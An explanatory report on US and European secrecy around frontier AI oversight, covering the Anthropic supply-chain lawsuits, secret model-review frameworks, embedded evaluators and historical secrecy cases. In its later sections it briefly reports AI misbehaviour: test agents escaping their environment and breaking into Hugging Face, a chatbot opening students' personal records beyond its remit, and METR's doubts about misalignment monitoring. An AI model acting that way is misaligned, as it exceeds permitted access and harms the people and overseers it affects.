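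The center has continued to publish some work, so the claim that it stopped is too broad. NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, more than a month after the reported order. Its website has since added a post on the next version, GLM-5.3, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks, with comments open until February 2027. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry abilities that it had developed with the center.

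The pause probably affected mainly reviews of American companies' models, the ones the new framework covers. Even before June, the public had no right to those reviews. The Congressional Research Service notes that the center's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials were able to end the earlier practice without changing any law.

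### Military and intelligence uses

US law treats a computer system as a national security system if, among other things, it involves intelligence work, the command of military forces or equipment that is part of a weapon. The ordinary safeguards for federal AI, set out in a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (M-25-21), require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and monitor it afterward. These safeguards do not apply to national security systems, and neither did the 2024 rules they replaced.

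President Biden had filled the gap in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses outright, such as removing human control from a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. It required agencies to assess the risks of other high-impact uses and keep an inventory of them. The memorandum had a classified annex, but the public could read the list of banned uses.

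NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It gave officials until September 3 to write a new policy for AI in national security systems and a new classified annex. The policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", and NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish it. The intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense must also draw up standard methods for testing AI and publish them "where appropriate".

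Some older limits remain in force. The Constitution and the privacy statutes still apply, as NSPM-11 acknowledges. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also remains, though the memorandum orders an update. In December 2024, Congress declared in the annual defense law that AI should not weaken the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A president cannot rescind a statute, but this one states a policy and gives no outsider a way to enforce it.

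The memorandum also weakens a check that suppliers provided. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the Department of Defense then declared the company a supply chain risk. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent companies from disabling or changing, without government approval, any AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers, not to Congress.

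The government reasonably argues that a commander should not discover in battle that a supplier has switched off a system, and that voters did not elect AI companies to set military policy. But a supplier's terms were one of the few limits on classified uses that outsiders could write and read.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that the Biden rules slowed adoption with "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, replies that the new memorandum, NSPM-11, pays only lip service to constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and censorship, but it leaves commanders and agency heads to ensure that their own organizations comply.

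### Exclusions in European law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its risks and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general models. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. If a police force starts using a system that an army bought for the battlefield, the act applies to that system. A company that sells one model to both the public and the army must meet the act's duties for the public version.

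The article applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also exempts a private contractor that runs a system solely for an intelligence service, and AI regulators cannot examine that system. EU privacy law, by contrast, still binds companies that handle data on a government's orders.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in 2024, has a looser exemption. Under Article 3, the convention does not cover national defense, and governments need not apply it to activities "related to" protecting their national security, a phrase that could cover a system with many other uses. Those national security activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the convention creates no body to check that they do.

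### What outsiders can still see

Outsiders can see much more of frontier AI than they could of nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial model, probe it for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Researchers can download open models and examine their internal workings. Companies publish reports on the safety tests of their new models. Most of what the public knows about the government's role in the GPT-5.6 launch came from press leaks and OpenAI's announcement.

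These reports have an obvious weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or on outside testers they choose. Customers also cannot examine a model that a company uses internally but has not released.

State laws fill part of the gap. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. California's law has a security exemption that lets a company redact passages to protect national security, public safety or its own trade secrets. But the company must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. Federal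 agencies face no comparable duty under Executive Order 14409.

### The reasons for secrecy and the replies

The best argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that publishing its hacking tests could show attackers which techniques the strongest models have mastered and let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but she wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger review and the standard of evidence. She points out that export rules gave exact key lengths for encryption while officials kept their assessment methods secret. Because those limits were public, outsiders could show how weak they were.

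The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability, unlike key length, is not an exact number. A published limit on the computing power used in training would be easy to apply, but De Mooy concedes that developers could get around it, for example by improving a model after its main training with little extra computing. She therefore proposes a published limit only as a first screen, followed by the classified tests.

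The government says it withholds the list of early users because it comes from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for security purposes. An attacker who knew which hospitals or utilities lacked early access could also target them first. That is a good reason to withhold the names, but not the criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress warns that without published criteria, a president could give one political party's committee early access and refuse the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, though outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

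De Mooy also asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The government already publishes similar figures for secret surveillance. It has not explained why a count of AI models would be more sensitive.

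## How have courts, auditors and legislators responded to the secrecy around AI?

The closest public examination of the government's security claims about AI came from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on March 9, 2026, challenging the Department of Defense's decision to exclude the company as a security risk. The government relied on the same short memo in both cases, unsuccessfully in California but successfully in Washington.

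### How one dispute reached two courts

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense accepted those terms, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

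On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the act would have treated the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

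The department completed the paperwork on March 3 under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary keep a risky supplier out of sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. Congress allowed only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

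### What the California judge checked

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She could read everything the government relied on. Section 3252 sometimes lets the department limit disclosure, but its lawyers filed the entire record on the public docket.

The department based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat, but he did not explain how it could do so.

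Anthropic's witnesses explained that once the department has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. The model does not change by itself, and each new version is a separately trained model that the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In a declaration on March 17, Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that the department could not trust Anthropic.

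Lin then asked why the department had lost that trust. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the usage limits had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close". Lin concluded that the government had punished criticism and had not shown a real fear of sabotage.

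Lin also found that the department had denied Anthropic a fair process. Before labeling an American company a security risk, the government must normally disclose its unclassified reasons and let the company respond, unless the matter is urgent. Lin saw no urgency, and she thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's mistake about how Claude works. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written it instead.

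Lin did defer to the department on some points, leaving it free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She also rejected the company's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not argued this adequately. She accepted that courts should be at their most deferential when officials predict supply chain risks, but she read the record and found nothing in it to support the government's prediction. In *Reynolds*, by contrast, the Supreme Court had accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the accident report.

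Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative group that supported the government in court, agreed that national security should not end judicial review. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, which her order allowed, but it does not justify the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, because the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to impose it.

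### What the appeals court accepted

The Washington judges were more cautious, and in April they refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not decide them. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The judges also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

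By the hearing on May 19, two of the three judges were no longer focused on the alleged kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas telling the lawyers to forget that concern and focus on the fact that "the model is unpredictable". The article notes that this is true of AI models generally.

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the department. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that using Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas read this to include openly restricting a product for good reasons, because he thought the supplier's motive was irrelevant.

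Anthropic said it had no back door into Claude. Katsas answered that the company shapes the model's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. Lin had earlier rejected the same concern because the department tests every version and decides when to install it.

The majority also accepted the department's explanation for choosing the most drastic remedy. Katsas reasoned that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every use of Claude by every major contractor. Lin had found no sign in her case that officials had considered anything milder. The department had skipped advance notice under the 2018 law by claiming urgency, although it wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The majority held that any error in skipping notice was harmless because the department sent its supporting materials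 on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reverse his decision.

On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation.

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from differences between the two laws. Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, a much harder test to meet than the other law's. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that definition. But retaliation and fair process are constitutional questions, so the answers do not depend on how a statute defines risk.

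The judges were also reviewing different actions. Lin examined the president's and Hegseth's posts, which were full of insults and went far beyond the military's purchases, while the appeals court reviewed only the formal exclusion under the 2018 law. This difference only partly explains the appeals court's finding on free speech, because the department's reasons in both cases came largely from Michael's memo, which included complaints about the press. The appeals court majority accepted the department's account of its motive, while Lin tested that account against what officials had done before and after.

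### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" covers only deliberate subversion and deception because the statute lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

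She also considered Anthropic's likely replacement, which would face this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". It is hard to see how Katsas's reading avoids this problem, because nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. A supplier that wanted to avoid the designation would have to drop its own limits, or at least stop defending them in public.

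In the California case, trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such treatment would discourage professional debate. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the appeals ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. The trade groups have a commercial interest in narrow exclusion powers, but the fear is realistic because both the majority and Henderson understood Katsas's reading to mean that the law applies without proof of bad intent.

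On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In a narrower criticism, Frazier (2026) wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while the record of Congress's deliberations points to different threats. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials also urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

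The request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full appeals courts grant very few requests for rehearing.

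In the meantime, Anthropic has won back much of what it lost outside the Department of Defense but remains excluded from the department's supply chain. Lin's ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and found that most of the agencies Anthropic sued had cut it off unlawfully. The exclusion under the 2018 law still stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not in work for other customers.

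### The suit for the AI framework

The public does not know how the government reviews the most capable models before release, because the framework it completed in August is secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text that month under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. The group also asked which companies were taking part and what law authorized the arrangement.

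Protect Democracy filed a motion for a preliminary injunction with its complaint to get a quick order. Its supporting witnesses included Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press. Legislators and journalists normally examine new regulatory systems, so their statements help show why delay matters.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. That changed the dispute from how fast officials must answer to whether their reasons for secrecy are lawful. The judge could quickly read a seven-page framework in private, but judges usually rely on the agency's sworn explanation.

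A judge has unusually good reasons to look at the text in this case, because the government had already shown a draft to three companies and the accounts of whether the text was classified are hard to reconcile. If the classification claim fails, the government can still withhold records to protect companies' confidential business information, which may cover many of the emails about early users, or to protect internal deliberations. Courts generally do not allow agencies to use the deliberations ground for a policy they have already adopted, so the strongest request is for the framework itself.

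### What Congress and its auditors can see

Section 3252 lets the defense secretary skip the hearings that a contractor normally gets, but Congress required him to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that simply asserted that no milder measure was available.

The government argued in court that mistakes such as leaving the explanation out of the letters to Congress were harmless. Lin answered that Congress's failure to request more information did not show what it would have done with a proper briefing. The committees could have noticed the omission from the letters alone, without a clearance or an investigation. A notice to Congress protects a company only if someone there reads it critically and asks for the missing information.

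Legislators lack even that formal right for the framework, since Executive Order 14409 requires no reports to them. Allen describes the result as a process with no oversight from Congress or from technical experts outside the executive branch. Protect Democracy, a lawyers' group, is suing for the records and so has a side in this dispute. Members of Congress may have received private briefings, but they could not easily tell voters what those briefings contained. Concern about the secrecy extends beyond the president's opponents. Senator Budd has written to the White House asking it to let the government's civilian testers publish.

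Congress could replace these arrangements with a law, and Anthropic has tried to shape that law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the company had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Had it been law in June, the Commerce Department would have needed to meet that standard in court before issuing the order that took Anthropic's own Fable model offline.

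The bill also sets a high bar by requiring officials to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. A model could make attacks on power grids much easier without meeting that test, and by the time officials could prove that it did, it might be too late to act. Evaluators would not need a license, so the bill offers little assurance that the people testing a model are competent or independent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The company has an interest in how the government regulates it, though its experience in June and in the supply chain dispute also gives it better reason than most to want a court involved.

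Auditors played no visible part in the Anthropic dispute. In support of the designation, the record before Lin contained papers from March 2 and 3, statements prepared for the lawsuit, and one preliminary report by a private vendor. That report was dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum and gave no evidence of the risks he later cited. An inspector general reading the same file could have seen that the wrong official had assessed the risk and that nobody had recorded any alternatives. Instead, these faults became public because a company with billions of dollars at stake could afford to sue.

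The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could examine how officials choose early users for unreleased models, since that is an administrative decision about who gets a benefit. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark would be harder to examine because audits of intelligence work are limited. The executive order does not call for an audit, so Congress would have to request a review or the GAO would have to start one on its own.

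### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Private evaluators have gained access to AI companies through contracts. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

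In November OpenAI made similar agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. A delay matters most when a company is about to release a model, because a warning published a month later cannot affect the decision to release it.

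METR's review of one of Anthropic's safety claims suggests that this kind of access can produce real criticism. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR (October 2026), in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section*, agreed that this was probably right, but attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and only a little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

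The public version of METR's review leaves out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that the secret evidence was unfavorable, but they cannot judge how serious it was. METR still told readers more than the Senate's 1978 summary on the DES cipher told skeptics, because it explained how the hidden material had changed its opinion.

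METR has access similar to a bank examiner's but less power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can publish its findings and hope that customers, legislators or the company's own staff respond. METR also works by agreement, and the company decides whether to sign the next contract. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot give evaluators access to the government's classified benchmark or its reasons for approving a model, because those secrets belong to the government.

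## What does the record predict for outside scrutiny of frontier AI?

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA reviews unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. It compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Nobody outside the arrangement can yet check whether those decisions were sound. But the record of earlier exemptions shows how hidden mistakes came out, who found them and who then acted, and it supports predictions specific enough to be proven wrong.

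### How hidden matters came out

The table lists eleven cases from the nuclear, cryptography, surveillance and procurement records whose dates are reasonably clear.

| Hidden matter | Time hidden | Who brought it out | Overseer that then acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomber crash report that held no secrets about the plane's equipment | Nearly 47 years from the Supreme Court's 1953 ruling | A victim's daughter | None; the courts refused to reopen the case |
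| A 1947 order to hide human radiation experiments that might prompt lawsuits | 47 years | A citizens' committee that President Clinton appointed | The same committee, by publishing it |
| The NSA's copying of international telegrams | 30 years | Senate investigators, after press reports about the CIA | Congress, with the 1978 surveillance law |
| A secret estimate of mercury losses at the Oak Ridge weapons plant | 6 years | A newspaper's records request | A federal trial court, in 1984 |
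| Cost overruns on the A-12 attack aircraft | At least several weeks in 1990 | The contractors | None outside the department; the defense secretary canceled the aircraft |
| A weak check in the Clipper encryption chip | About 1 year | A researcher at AT&T | None; customers rejected the chip |
| Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | Almost 12 years until official confirmation | Edward Snowden's leak | An appeals court and Congress, in 2015 |
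| A possible trapdoor in a random number standard | About 1 year | Two Microsoft researchers | The standards body NIST, six years later |
| The NSA's collection of purely domestic messages | 3 years | The government's own report to the surveillance court | The surveillance court, in 2011 |
| Errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page | About 3 years | The Justice Department's inspector general | The surveillance court |
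| MI5's false statement about an informant | Up to 3 years | A BBC reporter's notes and recordings | The High Court and Britain's surveillance tribunal |

In seven of the eleven cases, the people who exposed the matter held no oversight post. A lack of power rarely stopped overseers. The surveillance court could have refused the domestic collection and the faulty wiretaps, and British judges could have rejected MI5's account, but none of the judges knew the facts.

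### Six predictions and what would refute them

Courts will probably be more willing to enforce procedure than to question a security judgment. In California, Judge Rita Lin faulted the Department of Defense for denying Anthropic notice and letting the wrong official assess the risk. In the 1999 encryption case, judges objected to a licensing system that offered no court review. Judges deferred to the government when the dispute was about the security risk itself, as in *Reynolds* and Philip Karn's case over an encryption diskette. Confidence in this prediction should be moderate, because Lin also found no evidence of a sabotage risk, and the appeals court in Washington excused the missing notice as harmless.

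A ruling that the NSA had wrongly judged a model dangerous would refute this prediction, but such a case would be hard to bring because the White House order of June 2026 expressly creates no right enforceable in court. The suit seeking the government's unpublished review framework is a likelier test. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports an official's remark that the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a critic who answered that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". If the judge orders release, it will probably be because the classification was faulty or the document is settled policy, not because the judge found that disclosure would be harmless.

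The best-supported prediction is that auditors will see only what a statute names, and sometimes less. No law clearly gives the Pentagon's weapons testers access to every classified program, and a directive keeps GAO out of most core intelligence work. The nuclear safety board has an explicit right of access, yet it counted eight denials in a year. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the June order gives GAO no role. The prediction would be wrong if GAO published a report on the secret benchmark without any new law on access.

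Private briefings to a few legislators are also unlikely to correct mistakes. Senator Rockefeller knew about warrantless surveillance in 2003 but could do nothing except keep a copy of his letter. In the U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3, five Democrats, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked the administration which legal powers it was using to restrict AI models, who made the decisions and how a company could appeal. The senators would have had little reason to ask if private briefings had settled those questions. This prediction is the hardest to test, because a successful private correction would stay private. Declassified records showing that a committee had reversed a decision before the press reported on it would count against the prediction.

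Leaks and outside experts will probably reveal errors in the government's AI reviews before any official overseer does. The main evidence is the seven cases in the table. VandeHei's report fits them, since it gave the public its first account of the rejected models. The prediction would be wrong if an inspector general or the government's own civilian testers were the first to publish a serious mistake. Outside experts are at a large disadvantage because they can usually test only the versions that companies release.

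Controls will loosen where they cost American companies sales, as they did for encryption. In June 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after eighteen days. In their letter, the senators repeated the argument that software firms made in the 1990s. They wrote that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June restrictions, and that a company under attack had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

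By the same logic, a restriction on research that companies are not yet selling should last longer. The prediction rests mainly on one historical case. A control that lasted two years would refute it if the control cost several leading American companies major sales while foreign substitutes were available. Looser rules are also not necessarily more public. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies accepted the unpublished review framework at a White House meeting.

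Finally, the secrecy will probably spread beyond its original purpose. Restricted Data covered civilian nuclear power as well as bombs, and the state secrets privilege grew from withholding documents to ending whole lawsuits. The June order covers only hacking ability, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that national security designations expand when nobody defines them. Nguyen saw this process from inside as the NSA's chief AI officer. The prediction will have failed if officials publish a definition and still limit secret reviews to hacking at the end of 2028. Encryption controls eventually shrank, so expansion is most likely for powers that cost companies little.

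### Why the sample is biased

The table includes only cases that became public, so it can overstate the share of errors that outsiders discover. Suppose an agency makes 100 errors. Its inspectors quietly fix 80, outsiders expose 7, overseers publish 4, and nobody finds the other 9. Outsiders would account for 7 of the 11 public discoveries, or 64%, but only 7 of all 91 discoveries, or about 8%. These numbers are invented, but no public evidence rules them out. The table therefore supports the claim that public correction usually starts outside the oversight bodies, but not the claim that inspectors find few errors.

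Delays also look shorter in recent cases, but part of the improvement may be an illusion. The three matters from the 1940s stayed hidden for thirty years or more, while none of the later ones stayed hidden for longer than twelve. An error that officials made in 2001 and that takes 47 years to come out would still be secret, so the record would not include it.

Cases where secrecy worked are also missing from the record, and VandeHei describes what may be one. By his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China would steal the work. This stayed secret for months, until the NSA publicly urged organizations to upgrade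 their encryption.

On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat. If so, the silence may have kept a dangerous method from attackers while defenders prepared. But an earlier warning might have given defenders more time, and outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger. In this case, at least, an agency disclosed a danger itself within months.

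Evidence that did not begin with a scandal suggests that secrecy produces frequent small errors, and that serious ones are much rarer than a list of scandals implies. The inspector general's sample of FBI wiretap applications turned up many unsupported facts, but the Justice Department judged only two errors material. Reviews of classification guides and of the government's court papers also found a lot of careless work.

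Complexity is a rival explanation for some of the failures, as it was for the cost overruns of secret weapons. An AI error may also stay unknown because nobody recorded it. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), a professional AI auditor, describes auditing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers noticed and fixed the error, but no rule required them to record it. August finds that most organizations keep no records of such incidents. Even full access to an organization's files would not reveal an unrecorded error.

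Complexity is a less convincing explanation when insiders already knew. August reports that teams at OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that the company's test agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The teams may have spent some of that time working out what the signs meant.

### Is AI more like the bomb or the cipher?

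The answer affects which predictions to trust, because the government kept control of nuclear weapons knowledge for decades but lost control of encryption.

Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive secrecy, makes a strong case for the nuclear comparison in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He likens the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities and argues that disclosure rules cannot stop Chinese espionage. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Riskier models would face mandatory safety evaluations, with secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building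 them as state secrets.

That top tier would closely resemble Restricted Data, and it would probably leave scientists just as unsure what they could publish. It would also be much harder to run. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. By one measure, almost half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so similar checks could exclude or delay much of the workforce. Anyone with full access to a model's weights can copy them easily. Even without that access, a rival can reproduce part of a public model's ability by using its answers to train a smaller model.

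In the same article, Sella Nevo, lead author of an AI security report for the research organization RAND, says that only the small groups who work directly with the weights of the strongest models would need the strictest protection. This narrower plan would leave most research staff, and most of the evidence about safety, outside the secure rooms.

Released models are closer to encryption, because private companies make them, many outsiders understand them, and customers can switch to strong Chinese models that anyone can download. Unreleased models are closer to the weapons plants, because only the developer and a few officials can see the evidence. Advanced chips are a scarce material of a sort, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Congress was holding hearings in December 2026 on allegations that Nvidia's chips had reached China. Outside experts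 and commercial pressure should therefore work fairly well as checks on products already for sale, and badly as checks on government decisions made before release.

Secret information about frontier AI is divided somewhat differently than it was in either earlier case. The Atomic Energy Commission held most of the evidence about its own plants. Today a company holds the model and its test results, while the government holds the benchmark and the reasons for its decisions. An overseer needs information from both, and either can refuse to share it.

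### The double black box

Law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secret programs harder to check. The outer box is classification, which keeps outsiders from seeing what an agency does. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may be unable to explain.

*Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book on the Miller Center's site, describes how the use of algorithms affects each group that normally checks an agency from within or outside. A government lawyer can question a human official about the reasons for a decision, but may be unable to find out what an algorithm weighed or whether its training data included messages collected without a necessary warrant. Engineers gain influence over legal questions because they choose what the system should prioritize. Legislators already struggle to understand complex secret technology.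 When something goes wrong, responsibility may lie with the developer, a contractor or the official who relied on the system, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors. Deeks also thinks that leaks and disagreements between agencies will become somewhat weaker checks.

Her argument has a precedent that did not involve AI. The intelligence director's office once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and gave the surveillance court a false description of them. But most of the errors in the table could be recognized without technical expertise. Anyone who read the documents could have seen that the crash report described no secret equipment, or that an FBI file contradicted an application. Classification was the main obstacle to oversight in those cases, and it would also obstruct oversight of an AI program that was easy to explain.

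AI systems can also leave better records than people do. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and plans tools that let authorized reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and actions behind a decision. OpenAI sells these systems and has an interest in the argument, and the sum is small. But the FBI's searches for Americans in its surveillance data could be counted only after a court insisted that the bureau record which searches concerned them. A complete log would show what officials asked and what they did with the answer, which is often what an investigator most needs, though it would not explain why a model made a recommendation.

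The Anthropic litigation gives mixed evidence on whether judges can handle technical questions about AI. Lin rejected the sabotage theory after witnesses explained the technology, but Judge Gregory Katsas, in Washington, focused on the model's unpredictability. If courts treat unpredictability itself as a security risk, the opacity of AI models could give them a reason to defer to the government on every AI system it buys.

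Deeks's proposals in Just Security include a statute for high-risk uses modeled on the covert action law, regular reports to Congress and a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She also expects allies and technology companies to act as checks, since the government needs their help. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, agrees with Deeks about the problem but doubts some of her remedies. She argues that notifying Congress works for separate events such as a covert operation, but an AI system for battlefield command may run all day. She also thought companies were unlikely to restrain agencies they were eager to supply. Anthropic did refuse the military's terms a few months after she wrote, and the government excluded it, so companies can resist but may face serious consequences.

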